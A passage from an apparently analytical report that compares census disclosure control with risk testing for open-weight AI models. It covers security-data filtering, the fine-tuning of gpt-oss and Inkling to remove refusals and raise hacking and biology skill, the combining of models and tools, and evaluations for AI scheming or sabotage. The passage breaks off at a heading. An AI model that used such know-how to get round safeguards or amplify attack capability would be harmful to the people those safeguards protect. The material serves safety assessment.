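Filtering out the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect was small compared with the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 and the filtered version 47.7 points higher, so about five-sixths of the gain remained after filtering.

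The most likely reason is that much of the skill is general coding ability. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it will behave in unusual conditions, try something, and learn from failure, as a programmer does when fixing bugs. A developer can therefore remove all the hacking material from the training data and still teach the model most of what hacking requires. Similarly, a statistical office that deletes the income column may leave job title, postcode and house size, from which anyone can make a good guess at income.

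This comparison is less clean than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the filtered version started with whatever security knowledge Kimi K3 already had. The US standards agency NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a different set of attack tasks, so this knowledge was not trivial. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. A model trained from the beginning without security data might have scored well below 81%, but we can't tell from these figures how far below.

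Placing the two versions on a risk-utility map would also require their scores on ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues cite coding as an example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A stricter filter that removed difficult debugging exercises might lower the hacking score much further, but would also make the model worse at the work most customers want from it.

Moonshot judged the model's remaining ability by comparing it with other models. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's account, the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a sensible way to avoid the largest single jump, but it relies on the moving baseline discussed earlier. Publishing the with-and-without comparison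 was more useful, because few developers have told outsiders how much their filtering achieved. The figures show that a claim like "we removed cyberattack data" can be true of a model that still solves four out of five attack tasks.

### Processing after publication

Differential privacy, the limit on how much one person's record can change a published result, has a property that no treatment of a model's abilities can match. Suppose an office publishes a result M(D) from a confidential file D, with a privacy loss of at most ε. Somebody then applies any procedure f to the result. The procedure can use other data and unlimited computing power, provided it doesn't consult the confidential file again. For every file D′ that differs from D in one record, and every set T of possible conclusions,

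Pr[f(M(D)) is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) is in T]

This is the original limit with the same ε, so later processing cannot increase the privacy loss. The limit holds because a conclusion falls in T exactly when the published result belongs to the set of results that f maps into T, and the definition of differential privacy covers every set of results. If f is randomized, the limit holds for each possible outcome of the random choices, and so holds overall.

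The original limit will therefore still hold even if the neighbour keeps a noisy count for thirty years and analyses it with software that doesn't exist yet.

Weights have no such property. Let A(W) be the number of attack tasks, out of 100, that a model with weights W completes. The matching promise would be

A(f(W)) ≤ A(W) for every later procedure f

Further training can make a model more capable than the version its developer trained. Heron completed 5 tasks as its developer had trained it and 60 after fine-tuning, which restored an ability that was already in the weights. Training on new material can also add abilities that the model never had. If somebody taught Heron about a type of hospital equipment absent from its original training data, it might complete 75 tasks, more than any version its developer had tested.

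The developer could try to keep the promise by defining A(W) as the highest score anyone could ever reach by training the model further. The inequality would then hold, but nobody could calculate A(W), because it would depend on data and training methods that do not yet exist. A test before release that reaches 60 shows only that the highest possible score is at least 60, so later training might still exceed it.

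Weights can have the privacy guarantee without any guarantee about the model's abilities. If a hospital trains a model with differential privacy and publishes the weights, someone who doesn't have the hospital's records can fine-tune the model to do something harmful without increasing any patient's privacy loss.

The two promises differ partly in what they cover. Differential privacy limits only what people learn from the office's release. If Rojas tells the neighbour her income over dinner, the privacy guarantee for the published count still holds. A developer worried about attacks on hospitals has to care about an attacker's final ability, including whatever the attacker adds to the weights, but can still ask how much the weights contributed. Suppose a filtered version of Heron completes 10 tasks on release. An attacker with a private collection of training material could get an older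 open model to 25 tasks and the filtered Heron to 55. The release has added 30 tasks to what this attacker can do, although a test of the published model would have found only 10.

### What new data and further training cost

Most census files have never had this guarantee either. In the earlier example, coarser categories left four women who fit what the neighbour knew about Rojas. Suppose the file also gives the number of rooms in each home, and three years later a property website lists the number of rooms in every house in the district. If only one of the four rows matches Rojas's house, the neighbour can now tell which row is hers, even though the file hasn't changed. Swapping, suppression and ordinary rounding can fail in similar ways when an intruder gets new information. Offices have published such files for decades, relying on judgement about what intruders were likely to know.

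But the office can inspect the worst case for a treated file. If every treatment fails, the intruder recovers the original records, which the office holds and can examine to decide how bad that would be. If every safeguard on a model fails, the attacker has the untreated model, which the developer can also examine, but the attacker can then train it further into something the developer has never seen.

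Fine-tuning takes skill, data and computing power, so a safeguard can protect people even if fine-tuning can eventually undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome enough.

Each of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, which would cost $136 at a rental price of, say, $4 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology documents they used, along with related datasets and tests, had cost their makers over $200,000 to create. Genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because few people have the expertise and fewer would help. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect data to be the main obstacle. They admit that 10,000 steps is not much in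 absolute terms, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little money.

Larger models cost more to train. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and although it uses only some of them at a time, an attacker would need far more than two chips to train it. That would stop most individuals, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

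The work needed to undo the changes by fine-tuning also protects against misuse only until one capable team does it and posts the modified weights. A developer therefore has to consider the best-equipped attacker who might share the result, even if it most fears attacks by people who can't train a model themselves.

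## Testing a release by trying to break it

Every estimate of risk depends on assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Statistical offices sometimes check those assumptions by having people attack the data before publication. Some AI developers now attack their own models before they publish the weights.

### The motivated intruder

In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a British anti-abortion group, asked the Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics. The department withheld the smallest counts because it feared they would reveal facts about individuals. In 2011 the High Court found its approach too cautious. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) says a key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the people counted.

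Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cited the case in 2012 when it recommended a "motivated intruder test", which is still in its guidance. A data holder imagines someone who wants to identify a person in the anonymised data, and judges whether that intruder would probably succeed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the test assumes that the intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will question people who may know something useful, but has no specialist hacking skills. Success means linking a real person to the right information. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, notes that data holders should disregard purely hypothetical chances of identification.

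A data holder can work through an attack on paper or recruit people to try one. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) divides a full test into four stages: collecting information about real people, putting it into the same form as the data, attacking, and checking the matches. In one test, collecting information on 100 people took about three months of one person's work.

### Eighteen intruders and a census

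The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran such a test before it published detailed tables from the 2011 census. It had swapped some households between areas, so a cell showing one person might describe somebody from elsewhere. Only people with security clearance could see the unpublished tables, so the 18 intruders were ONS staff and one contractor.

Each intruder chose an area and spent about three and a half hours with mock-ups of the riskiest tables. They had a second laptop with internet access and could spend up to £50 on paid websites. For each claim, they wrote down a name, an address, the table cell and how confident they were. ONS then checked the claim against the original census form.

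The intruders made more than 50 claims, of which about 45% were correct.

| Intruder's confidence | Claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| Very confident (80% or more) | 47% |
| Fairly sure (60–79%) | 67% |
| Uncertain (40–59%) | 38% |
| Doubtful (20–39%) | 11% |
| Guessing (under 20%) | None |

Even the most confident claims were wrong more often than right, though there were few claims at each confidence level. Intruders were right 61% of the time about themselves and their families but only 36% about neighbours. The one claim about a stranger was wrong. Swapping caused some of the mistakes, and others happened because intruders had forgotten what their own household put on the form.

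ONS had promised "sufficient uncertainty" about small counts. Tudor and colleagues took this to mean, at a minimum, that most claims should be wrong, and the tables met that standard. In its final review, ONS then prioritized the tables that intruders had found most useful, nearly all of which included age and sex, but it made only very minor changes.

ONS repeated the exercise for the 2021 census. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 of the 51 staff ONS recruited took part, working on it for three weeks alongside their normal jobs. They made 81 claims, mostly about family and friends, and 40 (49%) were correct. Yet ONS's slides, *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (2023), report that most intruders were unsuccessful. Both can be true if a few people made most of the correct claims.

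The 2021 test confirmed that detailed categories are risky in small areas. In the published version, ONS swapped between 7% and 10% of households and slightly altered about 14% of the counts in a typical table. Its online table builder lets users combine no more than four characteristics for the smallest areas. ONS does not say whether the test led to any of these measures.

### The harm in a false claim

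People can still make claims about individuals after swapping, but more of those claims will be wrong, and a wrong claim can also hurt someone. Suppose the neighbour finds a table showing one Chilean-born woman in the district with a severe mental illness, and tells the village that it must be Teresa Rojas. The woman in the table lives 20 miles away, and ONS swapped her household into the district. The neighbour has learned nothing private about Rojas, but the false claim can still damage her reputation.

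ONS could not easily help her. If it denied false claims and stayed silent about true ones, people would soon take its silence as confirmation. Confident claims can also damage trust in the census whether or not they are correct, and Tudor and colleagues expected the public to use such claims to challenge ONS's methods. Partly for this reason, the 2021 table builder blocks tables made up almost entirely of ones and zeros. ONS says these tables give "a perception of risk" as well as being risky.

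Errors have a different effect when someone misuses a model. A wrong instruction from the model will usually make an attack fail, but a clumsy attack on a hospital's computers may still shut them down.

### A pass mark fixed beforehand

Requiring most claims to be wrong is a poor pass mark. In the 2021 test, if just one of the intruders' wrong claims had been right, more than half of their claims would have been right. If they had added 20 wild guesses, all wrong, their share of correct claims would have fallen to 40%, but nobody would have been safer.

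A test in autumn 2026 used a better measure. The European Commission had required Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search records with rival search engines. d'Entremont and colleagues tried to find named people's searches in records from six countries. They started from public information, such as conference programmes, and used Google's Gemini model to look for searches that fitted each person.

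Before starting, they worked out the highest success rate they would accept. The strictest limit in existing standards for data that is not public was a 5% risk. They cut this to about 1%, because the intruder's information is often wrong and only about 23% of suspected matches can be verified. They then assumed a 30% chance that a recipient would attack the data deliberately and a 12.6% chance of a data breach. If V is the share of people an attack would identify, the condition is

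1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.01

This allows V to be at most 2.35%. Since five teams might attack the data, the limit for each team was about a fifth of that, or 0.47%.

The team targeted 98,501 people and correctly found at least one search for 93 of them, or 0.094%. Each success cost about €105 in labour, which would deter hardly anybody. The success rate was well below the limit, but 761 of the 1,972 suspected matches remained unresolved. If all of those had been correct, the rate would have been 0.867%, well above the limit. Alphabet paid for the study. It also checked the matches, because only Alphabet could tell which account had made a search.

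An attack's success rate depends on whether it is measured against the number of claims or the number of targets. When people reviewed Gemini's suggestions, 11.3% of the resolved claims were correct, and the team found 0.045% of its targets. Without that review, 5.2% of claims were correct, but the team found 0.122% of its targets. A pass mark based on the share of correct claims would have rated the unreviewed attack as less dangerous, even though it found more people.

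### OpenAI attacks gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker when it tested gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that refusal rates do not measure what a model can do after someone has changed it.

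OpenAI's researchers played the role of a technically expert group of attackers that could collect specialist data and spend at least $1 million on computing, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, and then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

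- **Biology.** On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 once, by a single point, and otherwise scored lower. It was generally the strongest of the open models, often by a small margin, but could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.
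- **Hacking.** Fine-tuning made little difference, and the model stayed below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon, which extra training on hacking did not cure.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They concluded that publishing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. OpenAI said the findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

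### Thinking Machines attacks Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar but less detailed test from 2026. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

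Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme or sabotage its work. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. None found that Inkling would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk and published the weights.

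In its account, Thinking Machines states no budget for the attacker, names no comparison models and gives no numerical pass mark. It also describes training the models only to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. OpenAI went further and trained gpt-oss in dangerous subjects, as a determined attacker might. The Inkling result is therefore good evidence about what happens when somebody removes the refusals, but much weaker evidence about what a well-funded group could teach the model.

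### Four tests compared

| | 2011 census | Google searches | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Competent member of the public with a few hours and £50 | Analyst at a rival search engine, with AI tools | Expert group with at least $1 million for computing | Someone who removes refusals; no stated budget |
| Who attacked | ONS staff and a contractor | Outside team paid by Alphabet | OpenAI staff, with some tests by SecureBio | The company's staff, plus four outside testers |
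| Pass mark | Most claims wrong | At most 0.47% of targets found | No single number; comparison with o3 and open models | No number; no material added risk |
| Result | About 45% of claims correct | 0.094% of targets found | Below o3 on most tests | Comparable to existing open models |

Small changes in an attacker's resources can change the result a lot. d'Entremont and colleagues cite an earlier attack that ONS commissioned on a survey of workers. Researchers correctly matched 6 of 50 people using free information, and 12 after they also bought commercial data at about £13 per person across the study. For a census, it may still be reasonable to assume a moderately skilled intruder, since few people would spend $1 million to learn Rojas's income. A developer releasing open weights has to assume an expert attacker, because one expert group can post a modified model for everyone else.

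ONS staff knew how the census worked, which probably helped them make better guesses about who was in the tables. OpenAI's researchers likewise had access to some of the best training methods. But both groups worked for organisations that wanted to publish. Outsiders can test a model more independently than a census, because anyone can check whether a model has solved a hacking task, while only the census office can confirm that a tester has identified the right person.

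A pass mark chosen after the test can shift to fit the results. OpenAI had defined its "High" level in advance, but not how far gpt-oss could exceed other open models before the company would withhold it. The researchers did not claim to make the final judgement on risk, which also depended on other evidence.

### How long a result lasts

A data holder who relies on an anonymity assessment should review it periodically and watch for new technology and newly public datasets, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the ICO's guidance. The 2010 US census shows why, since its tables had been public for years before the Census Bureau began in 2019 to release results from its own attack on them, which Abowd and colleagues later described in full.

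Intruders have also become more capable since the 2011 British test. Its 18 participants spent about 63 hours searching by hand and made some 50 claims. In 2026, d'Entremont and colleagues used AI tools to screen 98,501 people in 283 hours. A "reasonably competent" person can now do far more, so a release that passed in 2011 might fail the same test today.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that a release is vulnerable, but if an attack fails, it shows only that the people who tried did not succeed with the methods they used. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe".

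If testers try one method 100 times and fail every time, its true success rate is probably below 3%, because a method that worked 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of failing in all 100 tries. More failed tries would lower the 3% figure, but they wouldn't measure the risk from methods the testers never thought of. Likewise, the 60 tasks that Heron, the attack-writing model, completed after fine-tuning are only a lower bound on the risk, although a reader may easily mistake that score for the worst case.

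*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists several reasons its figures could be too low. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers had not restored the biology documents filtered out of the original training data. They also estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the hardest hacking contest problems if it had 367 tries at each. A victim would probably notice 367 attempts on a live system, but an attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could keep trying in private.

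This becomes more serious over time because published weights stay the same while training methods improve, so the highest score anyone can get from them never falls. For example, further training by Moonshot, without the security filter, nearly tripled Kimi K3's score on attack tasks between July and October 2026. Moonshot has far more money and expertise than most attackers, so this does not predict what a criminal could do in three months. But anyone with enough resources could also have trained K3 further, and a test of the published version would not have shown how capable it could become.

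An old test of a census file can also miss newer attack methods, but the most an attacker could recover is the original records, which the statistical office already holds.

### What developers could do now

Developers could specify the assumed attacker and the pass mark before they run the test. Zhang compares this to the plans medical researchers file before a trial, which commit them to a method of analysis before they see the results. Heron's developer might assume an attacker with five engineers, six months, $2 million for computing and the training methods available in December 2026. It could then require that, after fine-tuning, Heron complete at most 5 more tasks than the best existing open model and at most 65 in total. The limit of 65 would still apply if other developers kept releasing stronger models.

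The comparison model should go through the same fine-tuning. If Heron completes 60 tasks after fine-tuning and a rival model completes 45 without it, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the fine-tuning.

Developers could also publish results at several levels of spending.

| Spent on fine-tuning Heron | Tasks completed, case A | Tasks completed, case B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 45 | 20 |
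| $200,000 | 57 | 40 |
| $2 million | 60 | 60 |

The final score is 60 in both cases. In case A, more money spent on the same methods would probably add little. In case B, the score was still rising by 20 tasks with each tenfold increase in spending, so a government with $20 million might do much better. A developer that reported only the final score would hide this difference.

Outside testers could receive the weights in a secure workspace, with enough computing power to fine-tune the model themselves and the right to publish what they find. They might try methods that the developer's staff had overlooked or did not want to test.

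Finally, developers could schedule retests, perhaps every six months and whenever a much better training method appears. After a bad result, a developer could not recall published weights, but could warn defenders and use the finding to inform the next release. Retests are more useful while the developer still holds the only copy, because a bad result could still prevent the release. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from a limited API to monitored public use and then perhaps to open weights, and has promised to publish conditions for stopping. A developer could repeat the attack before each stage.

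Intruder tests take so much work that *The future of statistical disclosure control* recommends them only for new kinds of data, where other ways of measuring risk are hard to calibrate. Developers could similarly limit costs by saving the full test for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, and rerunning a smaller version with the latest training methods for minor updates.

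## When separate releases are combined

Most intruder tests cover a single release, but a real intruder can combine it with everything else available. Statisticians know this problem best as linkage, matching a record in one file to a record about the same person in another.

### Hospital records and a list of voters

In the 1990s many American states collected hospital records, removed the names, and gave or sold copies to researchers and companies. The records often still showed each patient's ZIP code (postal code), birth date and sex. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes paying $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which showed the same three facts with each voter's name and address. Anyone with both files could look for a patient and a voter who matched on all three, and so link a name to a diagnosis.

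The match is reliable only if few people share the same combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date. Cambridge's five ZIP codes, two sexes and the 36,500 possible birth dates in a century gave 365,000 combinations, or nearly seven for each of its 54,805 voters. If every voter had been equally likely to have any combination, about 86% would have had a unique one. Real voters cluster in certain age groups, so the true share was probably lower.

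Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that the three facts were likely to single out 87% of the US population. Using the town instead of the ZIP code lowered this to 53%, and using the county lowered it to 18%. But Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap without more detail about Sweeney's method. The lower figures, which still amount to most Americans, are safer to quote because Golle published a method that others can check.

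Golle also measured how much a coarser birth date helps. In 2000, ZIP code, sex and full birth date singled out 63.3% of people. Replacing the full birth date with the month and year reduced the share to 4.2%, and using only the year reduced it to 0.2%. A hospital that published just the year of birth would have prevented nearly all matches that relied on these three facts alone.

To name someone who is unique in a file, an intruder also needs a list of names that includes that person. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a later test in which Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers in a genetics project. About 579 of them had given all three facts. The team matched these to voter rolls and other public records and named 241 people, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct. By comparison, the intruders who attacked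 Britain's 2011 census tables were right about 45% of the time.

### Netflix ratings and public film reviews

In some files, almost any column can identify someone, so making a few columns coarser, as the hospital case suggests, may not be enough. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with names replaced by numbers. It offered $1 million to anyone who could use the ratings to improve its recommendations by a set amount. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

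Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their method compares what an intruder knows about one person with every record in the file. Each film whose rating and date roughly match the intruder's information adds to a record's score, and films that few people have rated add more. The method accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score is well above the next highest. A few mistakes in the intruder's information do little harm, since the other films still count.

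Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Releasing only a sample gave little protection. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the record they were looking for, their method usually found no match instead of choosing somebody else's record. Netflix had also changed little of the data. In the records of two acquaintances, at most 1 of 306 ratings in one and 5 of 229 in the other differed from the originals.

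They then tried the method with public reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they used only a few dozen reviewers. Two of these reviewers each matched one Netflix record far better than any other record, by 28 and 15 standard deviations. For one of the two, the private Netflix ratings suggested political and religious views that the public reviews did not reveal.

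Narayanan and Shmatikov call this part a proof of concept. They could not check the two names with Netflix, and two matches are too few to estimate how many IMDb users an intruder could find. The 99% figure applies to an intruder who already has eight of someone's ratings, and getting those ratings may be the harder step. Netflix disputed the analysis, but as Elliot and colleagues recount in *Functional Anonymisation*, it settled a lawsuit from subscribers and in 2010 cancelled a planned second competition.

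### Surveys of other data and registers of releases

To prepare for linkage, a data holder has to find out what other data an intruder could obtain. *The Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework* (Elliot et al.) suggests looking at public registers, estate agents' lists, social media, official statistics and similar files from other organisations. Data holders can also survey private databases, because the forms used to collect their data are often public. For example, they can guess most of the columns in a gym's database from its membership form.

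The European Data Protection Board gives similar advice in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation. It recommends mapping the data early, along with any further information that others hold or could reasonably get. It warns that different people may hold the useful pieces. For example, a patient's friend may know the date of an operation but have no access to the file, while someone with the file may never have met the patient. The board also says it is hard to tell whether errors added to the data are large enough to prevent linkage.

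Elliot and colleagues advise holders to keep a register of everything they have shared or released, and to compare each proposed release with it. Suppose the health and transport ministries each publish a file without names that covers everyone in Teresa Rojas's district. Both files list sex, year of birth and number of children. The health file also lists illnesses, and the transport file also lists vehicles. The neighbour doesn't know Rojas's year of birth and can't tell which row in the health file is hers. But the neighbour knows that Rojas drives the district's only horse ambulance, and the transport file shows that its owner is a woman born in 1974 with three children. Only one woman in the health file matches that description, so the neighbour learns that Rojas has epilepsy.

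If the health ministry had compared its file with the transport file before publishing, it could have replaced the year of birth with a ten-year band. But a register of the health ministry's own releases would not have listed the transport ministry's file. Elliot and colleagues think organisations that publish open data about the same people should ideally coordinate, though they expect this to be very difficult.

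Even with a complete register, staff have a lot to check. If there are 30 earlier releases, a new one can be combined with them in 30 pairs, 435 groups of three, and more than a billion ways altogether. Staff therefore have to concentrate on likely combinations, such as files from about the same time that share some variables.

Culnane and colleagues compare outside datasets to the other drivers on a cyclist's route. The cyclist can wear a helmet and maintain the bike, but neither offers much protection from a drunk driver. They add that if an office assumes an intruder has certain files, its estimate is only a lower bound on the risk, because the intruder may have others.

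### Models, tools and other models

AI models also become more capable when combined with other software and models. A search tool supplies facts missing from the weights. A specialist model may predict the shape of a protein much better than a language model can. Agent software, often called scaffolding, lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. Another language model can check the first model's work or do part of it.

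OpenAI tested both sizes of its open-weight model gpt-oss with and without tools such as web browsing and a program for running Python code. The model card (the technical description published with the weights) gives their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 17.3% |
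| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 19.0% |

Each model had the same weights in both columns. With tools, the smaller model answered 59% more questions correctly than it did without them, and it outscored the larger model without tools. Some of the gain probably came from looking things up. The exam does not measure dangerous skills, and newer models score far higher on it. But a developer who had tested the smaller model only without tools would have underestimated what users could do with it.

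Combining two models can have a larger effect. Suppose a hospital wants to find and repair a flaw in its software. One model finds the flaw 90% of the time but writes a working repair only 10% of the time. For a second model, these rates are reversed. If success at one stage doesn't affect success at the other, each model finishes the whole job 9% of the time. A hospital that uses each model for the stage it does well succeeds 81% of the time. Nobody could predict this from the two scores of 9%, so developers should report results for each stage as well as for the whole task.

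The same is true of harmful work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own.

### The ceiling argument

Combination seems to have a limit for records that it lacks for models. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Linking files reveals at most facts that exist about the people concerned.
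2. Abilities have no such fixed stock, because people keep making new tools and models, and a combination may do things that none of its parts could do.
3. An assessment of one model therefore cannot put a ceiling on what a system containing that model can do.

The premise about records is largely right, though new facts accumulate as people move house, fall ill and post reviews. An old release can also weaken the privacy of reviews that a subscriber hasn't written yet. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has connected a subscriber's name to a viewing history, the subscriber can no longer safely discuss those films under a new pseudonym. People also use linked records to guess at things the records don't contain, such as a subscriber's politics. A correct guess reveals an existing fact, but even a wrong one may hurt the subscriber, as a false claim about Rojas could.

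A statistical office can use its original records to determine the most that its file could contribute to what intruders learn by linking it to others, even though it can't list everything they might learn. A model developer has no such record of what its model could contribute to future systems.

One reply to the argument is that harm needs more than ability. Somebody who wants to make a dangerous substance needs materials, money, a place to work and practical skill, and other people have defences. In a simplified form,

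chance of harm = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out × chance that defences fail

Suppose these chances are 20%, 10% and 50%, so the chance of harm is 1%. A perfect planning system would raise the first chance to 100%, but the chance of harm would still be only 5%. Anyone who knew the other two chances could calculate that maximum without testing any model.

The reply is strongest for harms that require difficult physical work and much weaker for attacks on software, which may require little more than a computer. The other two factors can also change. A system that coaches a beginner through practical work and helps to get past defences might raise them to 20% and 60%, which would raise the ceiling from 5% to 12%. Defenders can also use AI, which might lower the ceiling again.

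Tests of a model cannot set the ceiling by themselves. Evidence about materials, skill, money and defences can sometimes set it, but only for one kind of harm and for a limited time. A developer who relies on such evidence should say what it is and when it might stop being true.

### Measuring what answers reveal

The developer of a hosted model could try to limit how much anyone can learn from its answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, borrow ideas from privacy research for this purpose. They expect filters that check each answer separately to fail, much as deleting names from records failed to protect privacy, because people can combine the answers that the filters allow.

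Their measure starts with a question that the developer doesn't want the model to help with. If a conversation raises someone's confidence in the correct answer from p to q, the leakage is

q × log(q / p)

With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 10% to 90% counts as about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.02 because the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

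A developer could require the expected leakage from any one reply to stay below a limit ε, whatever the request and whoever among the expected users makes it. Over k replies in separate conversations, the total is then at most

kε + an allowance for connections between the replies

Losses in differential privacy add up without this allowance, but a model's answers need it because they may be useful only together. The allowance is zero if the answers are independent of one another, given what the person believed at the start.

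Glukhov and colleagues also describe a way to meet the limit, in which the model randomly withholds some replies. Suppose a single reply could leak up to 0.5, and the developer will accept a total of 1 over 100 requests. Even with no allowance for connections, the model may leak only 0.01 per request on average, so it can answer only 2% of the requests covered by the rule. Honest users would get 2% of the usual benefit from those requests. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method of enforcing such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction is tightest when their questions are close to the forbidden ones, so a vaccine researcher would lose more than a historian.

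This resembles a privacy budget, but it covers only knowledge of particular answers, not general abilities. The developer has to specify the forbidden questions and make assumptions about what users already know. If a user has a new search tool, or half the answer from another company's model, those assumptions may be wrong and the limit may not hold.

Under those assumptions, Glukhov and colleagues' work is a partial answer to the ceiling argument. A developer can in principle limit how much a hosted model adds to anyone's knowledge, though this makes the model much less useful to honest users. It can't do so after publishing the weights. Anyone who has the weights can ask as many questions as they like, so k has no maximum. They can also remove the code that withholds replies and fine-tune the model.

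### Registers and tests for whole systems

AI developers could keep a shared register of open models, specialist models and agent software, noting what each does well. Before releasing Heron, the attack-writing model from the earlier example, its developer could look for components that make up for Heron's weaknesses. It could then build the strongest system it can from public components alone, build the strongest it can with Heron added, and compare the two.

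| System | Attack tasks completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Best public system without Heron | 50 |
| Heron alone, after fine-tuning | 60 |
| Best public system with Heron added | 78 |

Comparing whole systems shows that the release adds 28 tasks. It would seem to add only 10 if the developer compared Heron alone with the existing system.

How much a register and such tests would catch depends on where the other components come from.

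| Heron combined with | Would a register list it? | Would a test before release catch the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Public agent software | Yes | Probably, if the developer tries that software |
| A specialist model published a year later | Only after publication | No, though a later test could |
| A criminal group's private tools | No | Only if the testers build something similar |
| Another company's hosted model | Yes | Perhaps, but the result may change when that company updates its model |

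A detailed register could also help attackers choose what to combine. Elliot and colleagues note that records of how an organisation anonymised its data can similarly increase the risk of disclosure. They suggest keeping the full records internal and publishing only a general account. Developers could likewise publish the list of components but share the results for dangerous combinations only with people who need them for defence.

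The register would be especially useful to whoever publishes the last component. Suppose Heron's weights are already public when a small company finishes agent software that would raise Heron's score from 60 to 75. Heron's developer can no longer withdraw the weights, but the company can still test its software with Heron and decide whether to release it. At present the company might not think to run this test, because it has never trained a model and its software can't attack anything by itself.

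## Releases that cannot be recalled and developers who do not wait

A publisher that notices a danger after releasing a file can take down its own copy, but two well-known data releases show that this achieves little.

### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 AOL, an American internet company, posted about 20 million searches that some 650,000 customers had made over three months. It intended the data for academic researchers but put it on a public website. AOL had replaced each customer's name with a number, which was the same across all of that customer's searches.

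Within days, two New York Times reporters had identified the customer behind one of the numbers (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*). The customer had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, houses sold in one neighbourhood, and several people called Arnold. The searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that she had made them. She had also looked up illnesses for friends, so a stranger reading her log could have drawn false conclusions about her health.

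AOL removed the file and apologised, and its chief technology officer left the company. But people had already copied the file, and some set up websites where anyone could search it.

### Australia's billing records

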